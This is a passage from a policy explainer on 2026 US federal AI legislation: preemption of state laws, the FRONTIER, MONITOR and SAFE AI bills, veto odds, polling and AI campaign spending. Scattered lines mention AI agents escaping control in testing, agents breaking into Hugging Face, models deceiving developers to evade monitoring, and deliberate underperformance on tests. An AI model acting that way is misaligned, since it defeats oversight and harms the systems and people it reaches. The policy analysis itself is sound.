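- A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue had to publish a safety framework and undergo audits twice a year.
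- A smaller one had to publish a report with each release, report serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and avoid knowingly false statements.
- One with revenue of $50 million or less fell outside the rules.

*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that these thresholds could miss a company with enormous resources but no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up run by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, might be one. The state laws put at least some duties on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

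The government would have set the standard, and private "independent verification organizations" would have done the audits. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for this approach over government testing because nobody yet knows how to prove that a powerful model is safe, and the science has to develop quickly. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a federal or state attorney general could have asked a court to block it. This would have given states a new way to stop a dangerous model, but they would have lost the power to write their own rules for developers.

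The draft covered some dangers better than the state laws and others worse. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft didn't require the harm in a catastrophe to come from a single incident, and that a safety incident could be reportable even if nobody was hurt. Many of the times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing might have been reportable. But the draft left out cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which all three state laws include.

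Lawyers and reporters disagreed about how much state law the draft would have overridden. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* says it would have spared both general laws and rules that apply after deployment, such as those on companion chatbots, but could have preempted all three frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says it would not have overridden a group of state laws that included Illinois's. The law firm's reading is more convincing because much of what the three states regulate happens during model development.

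House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call (2026) that the bill took the current floor on state legislation and turned it into a federal ceiling. A ceiling stops states from going further than the federal standard, whereas a floor, such as the federal minimum wage, lets them exceed it. Carson's group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

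Some critics of the draft objected only to its preemption of state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but "net-negative as written", and wanted Congress to fix it. This view is reasonable, because the draft's twice-yearly audits would have been stricter than anything in force, but it would also have stopped states for three years from responding to new dangers in AI development, and the technology might change completely in that time.

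The three-year limit was supposed to make the loss of state powers tolerable, but states have some reason to doubt that they would get those powers back on time. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

### The first FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks

Obernolte and Trahan responded on July 23 by introducing the part of the draft on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with four co-sponsors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that this took only seven weeks. The bill would still set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

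Trahan's compromise bill had narrower preemption. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. The bill also included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. One day after Trahan introduced it, the Senate in her own state, Massachusetts, approved outside evaluations of AI models, the kind of new state rule the bill would probably have displaced.

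It was also hard to get such a bill to a vote. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees advanced 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Some were modest. In June, for example, the House Science Committee approved an Obernolte bill to put the Commerce Department's AI testing center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, the department can rename or reorganize the center as it likes.

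House Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controls which bills get a vote, was in no hurry. He said on September 13 that he would call members back to vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress didn't yet understand. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) adds that Johnson wanted to start with a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the major labs. Johnson also repeated David Sacks's argument that the labs could slow down without help from Congress. His caution about writing rules too early has some merit, but it would be more convincing if the House had at least voted on proposals to gather information.

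In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Cruz were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would have given developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026). It would have let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in court. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

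This was probably the fullest version of the bargain so far. It was also a considerable change for Cruz, who a year earlier had tried to remove state rules without adding federal ones. But the negotiators disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. They also had not settled how much power the government would have. Cruz had already canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

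*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October the Senate bill appeared to be far from a deal. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill between the November election and the start of the new Congress. That fear gave Democrats another reason not to settle early, since they expected to have more power in January.

### The three bills of December 2026

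Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, but the two are still talking. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a draft text on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service's *Sen. Schiff Introduces Major AI Safety Package* (2026).

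The table mainly follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Maloy is the only Republican sponsor.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer |
| Regulator | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department |
| Evaluations | By independent verification organizations | By independent verification organizations | By government evaluators inside the companies, before a model's internal or external use |
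| Power to block a model | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes; every advanced model needs approval before release | Yes; models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a dangerous one |
| Liability | No new rule reported | No new rule reported | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| Effect on state law | Doesn't override stronger state laws | Doesn't override stronger state laws | Doesn't override stronger state laws |

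MONITOR comes closest to the "FDA for AI" that the White House rejected in July. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the administration already does, since officials have delayed releases and restricted who may use a model. They are partly right, but a company can still legally refuse an informal request, whereas under MONITOR it couldn't release the model if it refused.

SAFE AI goes furthest in other respects. The Commerce Department's testing center could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limits on what they put into developing new models. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which in practice would let it forbid fully automated AI research. A common limit would let American developers slow down together but wouldn't restrain Chinese developers, so the administration's worry about the race with China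 applies to this clause more than to any other in the three bills.

A limit on capabilities would also be hard to write. Benchmark scores can jump after a small technical change, and a company could deliberately make a model do badly on a test. Computing power is easier to measure, but a limit on it would miss capability gains from better methods. The draft lets the center choose what to limit, which lets it correct mistakes and gives it a lot of power over the industry.

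The bill's biggest weakness is its schedule. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress enacted the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. By comparison, one measure of how efficiently AI chooses research experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

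### Where the bills contradict the case for existing law

The administration says the government already has the tools it needs. Several clauses in these bills would create powers or duties that don't exist now or exist only in a narrow form.

The requirement to evaluate models before use is the clearest example. No general federal law requires developers to test powerful models. SAFE AI would require testing even for models that only the developer's own staff use, so it would cover some of the systems that caused accidents in 2026.

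SAFE AI would require incident reporting and add civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. The White House demanded incident reports in October without citing any statute. These bills would give officials a legal right to that information.

Intent is hard to prove under federal hacking law, so the SAFE AI bill would make developers liable to outsiders even for actions they hadn't intended. Bessent would have trouble objecting to this in principle, because he told Congress that holding companies liable for what they build was the best guarantee of safety.

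The power to block a model overlaps with existing law, since the Commerce Department used export rules against Anthropic in June. But those rules concern access by foreigners. A new statute could cover a model that is dangerous when Americans use it, and specify in advance what companies have to prove.

Gaps in existing powers don't prove that anyone should fill them. A defender of the administration could say that Congress left these gaps because private companies usually shouldn't need permission to develop software. But that is an argument about how much freedom developers should have, not about whether existing powers are sufficient. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, which undermines the claim that existing powers are sufficient. The White House seems to agree with the sponsors that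 outside audits are necessary but disagree about making them law.

### What each side refuses

The White House wants federal law to preempt state AI laws, but its March framework rejects a new rulemaking body, and Trump's June order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. Many Democrats and safety groups want federal duties, but won't give up state laws to get them. Jacobs describes SAFE AI as "a floor – not a ceiling". Some oppose preemption even when they see merit in the federal proposal. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the June draft for taking catastrophic risk seriously but still opposed its preemption because he thought states had done far more for child safety and consumers.

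A federal floor appeals to states but gives companies little reason to support the bill. Companies would take on new federal duties and could still face different rules in California and New York. At least one Republican, Maloy, supports the bill and accepts that states' rules may differ. She said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, a traditional conservative position on state power.

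Companies might still get some of the uniformity they want, because under all three state safety laws, a strict enough federal standard can replace at least some of the state's own rules. A strict federal minimum could remove much of the duplication with the states' consent. But it would not protect companies from a state that later adopted stricter rules, which is the protection the industry wants most.

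Timing makes a trade harder still, because preemption can start the day the president signs a bill, while a new regulator has to hire staff and write standards. If Congress combined the June draft's three-year bar with SAFE AI's 18-month delay, developers would spend half of the three years largely free of both state and federal safety rules. Congress could instead start preemption only when the federal duties begin, or override only the state rules that the new federal ones replace. The July version of FRONTIER took roughly the second approach.

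### The prospect of a veto

All these bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, which should make votes in committee and on the House floor easier to get. The bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

Trump could veto any bill the Democrats passed. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Basu thought in September that agreement on federal AI regulation was almost unimaginable that year and probably until early 2029, whichever party won Congress.

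Trump probably wouldn't veto every AI bill. He has acknowledged that some regulation is needed, and in his framework he asks Congress for a national standard. He would presumably sign a bill that overrode state laws and required little of developers. But all three December proposals, in their present form, would create the kind of regulator he opposes in the framework and leave stronger state laws in place. Londono thinks the threat of a veto is useful because it could push Congress toward a lighter law that addresses the main concerns. It could just as easily result in no law, since Democrats would have little reason to pass a weak bill that overrode state laws.

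The sponsors' best chance might be to attach AI rules to a bill that Trump needs. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because Congress had refused to use it to repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits. Both houses overrode him by wide margins, the only time they did so in his first term. Republicans who wouldn't override a veto of a separate AI bill might override one that threatened soldiers' pay. But the sponsors would first have to get the AI provisions into the bill, which Trump himself failed to do in 2025.

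A veto would spare developers new federal duties, but it would also leave them subject to state laws the administration opposes. Without a federal statute, SB 53 would stay in force, and the New York and Illinois laws would take effect on January 1, 2027 unless a court stopped them.

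## Who supports the administration's position, and who opposes it?

The administration wants Congress to override state AI laws and put few new duties on developers. Technology investors, trade groups and Republican leaders in Congress broadly support both aims. Most Democrats, many Republican governors and some Republican senators oppose them, and the largest AI companies are divided. Polls find large majorities in favor of more regulation, though answers about preemption depend heavily on how the question is worded. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so they will be able to investigate the administration's AI policy and block preemption, but they will need Republican votes to override a veto.

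### Supporters and their reasons

The administration's richest allies are investors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, have each given $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The news site NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. That is a little harsh, since a national framework could also contain strict duties, but the phrase is vague enough to cover one with almost none.

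Trade groups mostly argue for uniform rules. TechNet, which represents technology companies, says that one standard would help start-ups compete with larger firms and keep the country ahead of China. Free-market institutes worry more that early rules will be badly designed and protect established companies. They are less dependable allies because they dislike some of the administration's methods. R Street criticized the export ban on Anthropic's models, and TechFreedom opposed the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to override state laws with a policy statement.

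Republican leaders in Congress put more weight on China. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that AI needs "some guardrails, some safety measures", but that losing the American edge would threaten national security (Superville and Tang). Johnson's position leaves more room for a federal safety law than Trump's. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that AI development must accelerate without ground rules from governments.

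### Republicans who disagree

Seventeen Republican governors, along with state attorneys general and legislators from both parties, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

These Republicans oppose preemption for two main reasons. Some think states should govern themselves, whatever the subject. Others want to protect children and don't trust Congress to replace the state laws it would remove. The administration has tried to satisfy the second group by exempting child safety from the preemption it seeks. The exemption doesn't address the objections of governors who don't want to lose power over AI in general, but it could divide the opposition.

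A few Republicans also fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Senator Josh Hawley is investigating AI's "existential risk", Basu reports. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who was running for the Senate in Michigan, said in September that a warning from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had convinced him "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up.

### Democrats, attorneys general and advocacy groups

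Democrats agree that AI is an urgent issue but disagree on what to do about it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Senator Ruben Gallego has asked for a much milder measure, a bipartisan committee with subpoena power. Representative Lori Trahan and Senator Amy Klobuchar are between these positions and have been willing to discuss some preemption of state laws in return for federal safety duties.

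Democrats also have a practical difficulty with their own proposals. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, in a February 2026 survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to doubt that the US government could regulate AI effectively. Presumably this is largely because of who runs the government. The three leading bills would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, so until January 2029 Trump's appointees would decide which models to block. A Democrat who thinks the administration punished Anthropic for political reasons might hesitate to give it that power.

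State attorneys general want to keep laws they can enforce. Forty of them, from both parties, wrote to Congress in May 2025 to oppose the moratorium. Consumer and child-safety groups such as Public Citizen and Common Sense Media oppose preemption because states have acted on chatbots and children's privacy while Congress has not. Groups focused on catastrophic risk care more about testing frontier models. A federal law that handled testing well might satisfy some of them but still leave the consumer groups opposed.

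### Where the AI companies stand

OpenAI's position on preemption has come closest to the administration's. In March 2025 it asked the White House to protect developers from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It later backed a limit on liability in Illinois and warned of confusion over the Massachusetts bill. But it expressed support for New York's RAISE Act when the governor signed it, while still asking for a federal law.

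Meta has put money into state politics. An online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists Meta committees for state races in Texas and Illinois that had spent $1.9 million. Two more committees had $65 million unspent.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed, and has split from Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts proposal. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards", according to WYSU (2026). Anthropic isn't necessarily against preemption, but it wants strong federal rules in return. The White House framework of March 2026 offered none on catastrophic risk.

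The executives who endorsed slower development in September 2026 don't share a position on AI regulation. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei while his company xAI was suing Colorado over its AI law, but the two positions are compatible because that law had little to do with frontier models. Sam Altman also agreed, a year after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million of their own money to Leading the Future. An executive who wants every developer to slow down could reasonably prefer a federal rule to a state one, because only the federal government can negotiate with China.

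Basu writes that Trump's allies in Silicon Valley share David Sacks's suspicion that the safety warnings are a ploy for favorable rules. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page on the writer Molly White's spending tracker, notes that critics similarly accuse Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit its business. Amodei replied in October 2025 that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies from such rules, and that hurting start-ups would make no sense because so many of them are its customers.

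SB 53 largely spares start-ups, which supports his reply, but it could still favor Anthropic over large rivals. A law that requires what Anthropic already does costs Anthropic little and may cost a less careful competitor more. But that would be true of any safety rule supported by the most careful company, so it doesn't by itself show that the rule is bad. The investors making the accusation also have a financial interest, since lighter rules would save money for many of the companies they own.

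### What polls find about regulation

Most Americans want more AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Sixty-five percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 percent said about the right amount, and 8 percent said too much. Even among Republicans, 53 percent said too little. In another poll that March, 61 percent of Republicans favored regulating AI, compared with 56 percent of Democrats, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

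Competition with China doesn't seem to persuade most voters to favor rapid AI development. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters wanted AI developed carefully to manage risks, and 2 in 10 wanted it developed rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). This result is useful because the question included the administration's strongest argument. In a second Fox News poll, in May 2026, 77 percent thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026).

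Support also holds up for specific rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) gives the results of a June poll of 1,690 adults:

- 89 percent supported making companies disclose the results of safety tests.
- 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.
- 80 percent would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.

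The last two go well beyond SB 53. However, it is easy to support a safety test in a poll that doesn't mention delays or prices. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tried to address this by attaching counterarguments to its questions. In its June poll of 1,007 likely voters, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 percent to 21. The institute campaigns for AI safety, so its wording deserves some suspicion, but its results fit those of Fox News and Annenberg.

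Nearly all these polls came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so that summer's incidents can't explain the results. In October, MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74 percent of voters in a Harvard survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, which the White House opposes.

### Why polls on preemption disagree

Both sides can cite a poll on whether Washington should override the states. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), a Morning Consult survey of voters, found support for doing so. A YouGov survey the same month for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative family research group, found nearly the opposite, as reported in *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025). YouGov also asked a plainer question in *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025).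 Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) collects results that favor the states.

| Source | What people were choosing or judging | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 1,978 registered voters, November 2025 | 71% national, 29% states |
| Institute for Family Studies | Blocking state AI regulation through the defense bill | YouGov poll, November 2025 | 19% support, 57% oppose |
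| YouGov | The federal government "blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI" | 14,928 adults, November 2025 | Five answers, none above 30% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Whether federal or state governments should take the lead | 1,330 adult citizens, February–March 2026 | 52% federal |
| Balara, for Fox News | Who should have a great deal of responsibility | Registered voters, May 2026 | Industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |
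| Public Citizen | Whether voters trust states or the federal government more to regulate AI | Memo of April 2026 | States, by more than three to one |
| Public Citizen | Congress should not ban state laws on children's online safety and privacy | Likely voters, memo of April 2026 | 81% agree |

TechNet's question had no option for people who were unsure, and its phrase "50 individual states mandating" made the alternative sound burdensome. Morning Consult then read respondents a long series of statements, mostly in favor of a national standard, and asked again. Support rose only from 71 to 75 percent, so the statements had less effect than one might expect. The bigger problem is that Morning Consult didn't tell respondents how strict the national policy would be, or that states might lose their laws before it existed.

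The Institute for Family Studies' question has the opposite bias. It was about using a military spending bill to stop states from regulating AI, and some people may have disliked the tactic more than the aim. Trump voters opposed it by 43 percent to 25, but almost a third of them were unsure. In YouGov's plainer version, no answer was close to a majority, which suggests that many people don't have a settled view.

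The poll results are less contradictory than they look, because someone can want Washington to take the lead and still prefer federal minimum standards that states can exceed to limits that they can't, as the sponsors of the three leading bills do. Polls show some support for the administration on a national standard, but hardly any on removing state laws without a replacement.

### Campaign money

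Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, Stan reports, using White's tracker. Most of the money came from two networks with opposite aims.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light rules and one national standard | Stronger safeguards |
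| Best-known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic and its employees |
| Spending on White's tracker | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races, by an October count |
| Largest target | Against Alex Bores, $8.2 million | For Alex Bores, $13.2 million |

The donor lists are incomplete because each network has an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Public First Action had more than $50 million in April, though Anthropic was its only disclosed donor. Anthropic has stipulated that its money can't be used on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). That condition has limited effect if the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on campaigns. Amodei personally gave Public First another $1 million.

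Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future had singled him out for defeat, and he lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expense in such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

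The losses are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for AI money in particular. Most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, including some whom the pro-safety side supported, so the swing against Republicans explains much of the result. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nine defeats in the first twelve competitive races called, but that tally also covers the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than twice as much as the AI groups.

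Public First's Republican arm also spent about $1 million supporting Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, now the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. Such groups usually pick candidates who already agree with them, so her sponsorship doesn't show that the money changed her mind.

### What the November elections change

By mid-November Democrats had won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). They will control both houses from January 3, 2027, for the first time since 2023, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) notes.

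The 2026 midterms are weak evidence of a mandate for frontier safety laws. The law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. But a voter who objects to a nearby data center may have no opinion about safety plans. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), a Lawfare article, says AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign.

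The new majorities can hold committee hearings and demand documents from agencies and companies without Trump's signature. WilmerHale expects the committees to ask how staffing changes have affected the independence of CAISSI, the government's AI testing center. They could also demand the testing framework that the White House has kept secret, though the administration might resist in court. Democratic leaders can block a vote on any bill that only removes state laws.

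Congress could also use its control of spending to raise CAISI's budget or bar the Justice Department from funding the AI Litigation Task Force, which sues over state AI laws. Trump could veto a spending bill with those terms, but doing so could shut down part of the government.

Passing a safety law is much harder. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats would need five Republican senators to end a filibuster. They would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate to override a veto if every member voted.

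The elections may have a quicker effect in the states. Democrats also won a majority of the races for governor, and several states will have new attorneys general. WilmerHale expects far more state legislation on AI and advises companies to check how exposed they are to the new attorneys general. More state laws would worsen the patchwork of rules for companies, which might then accept stricter federal duties in exchange for a single standard. A month before the vote, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress.
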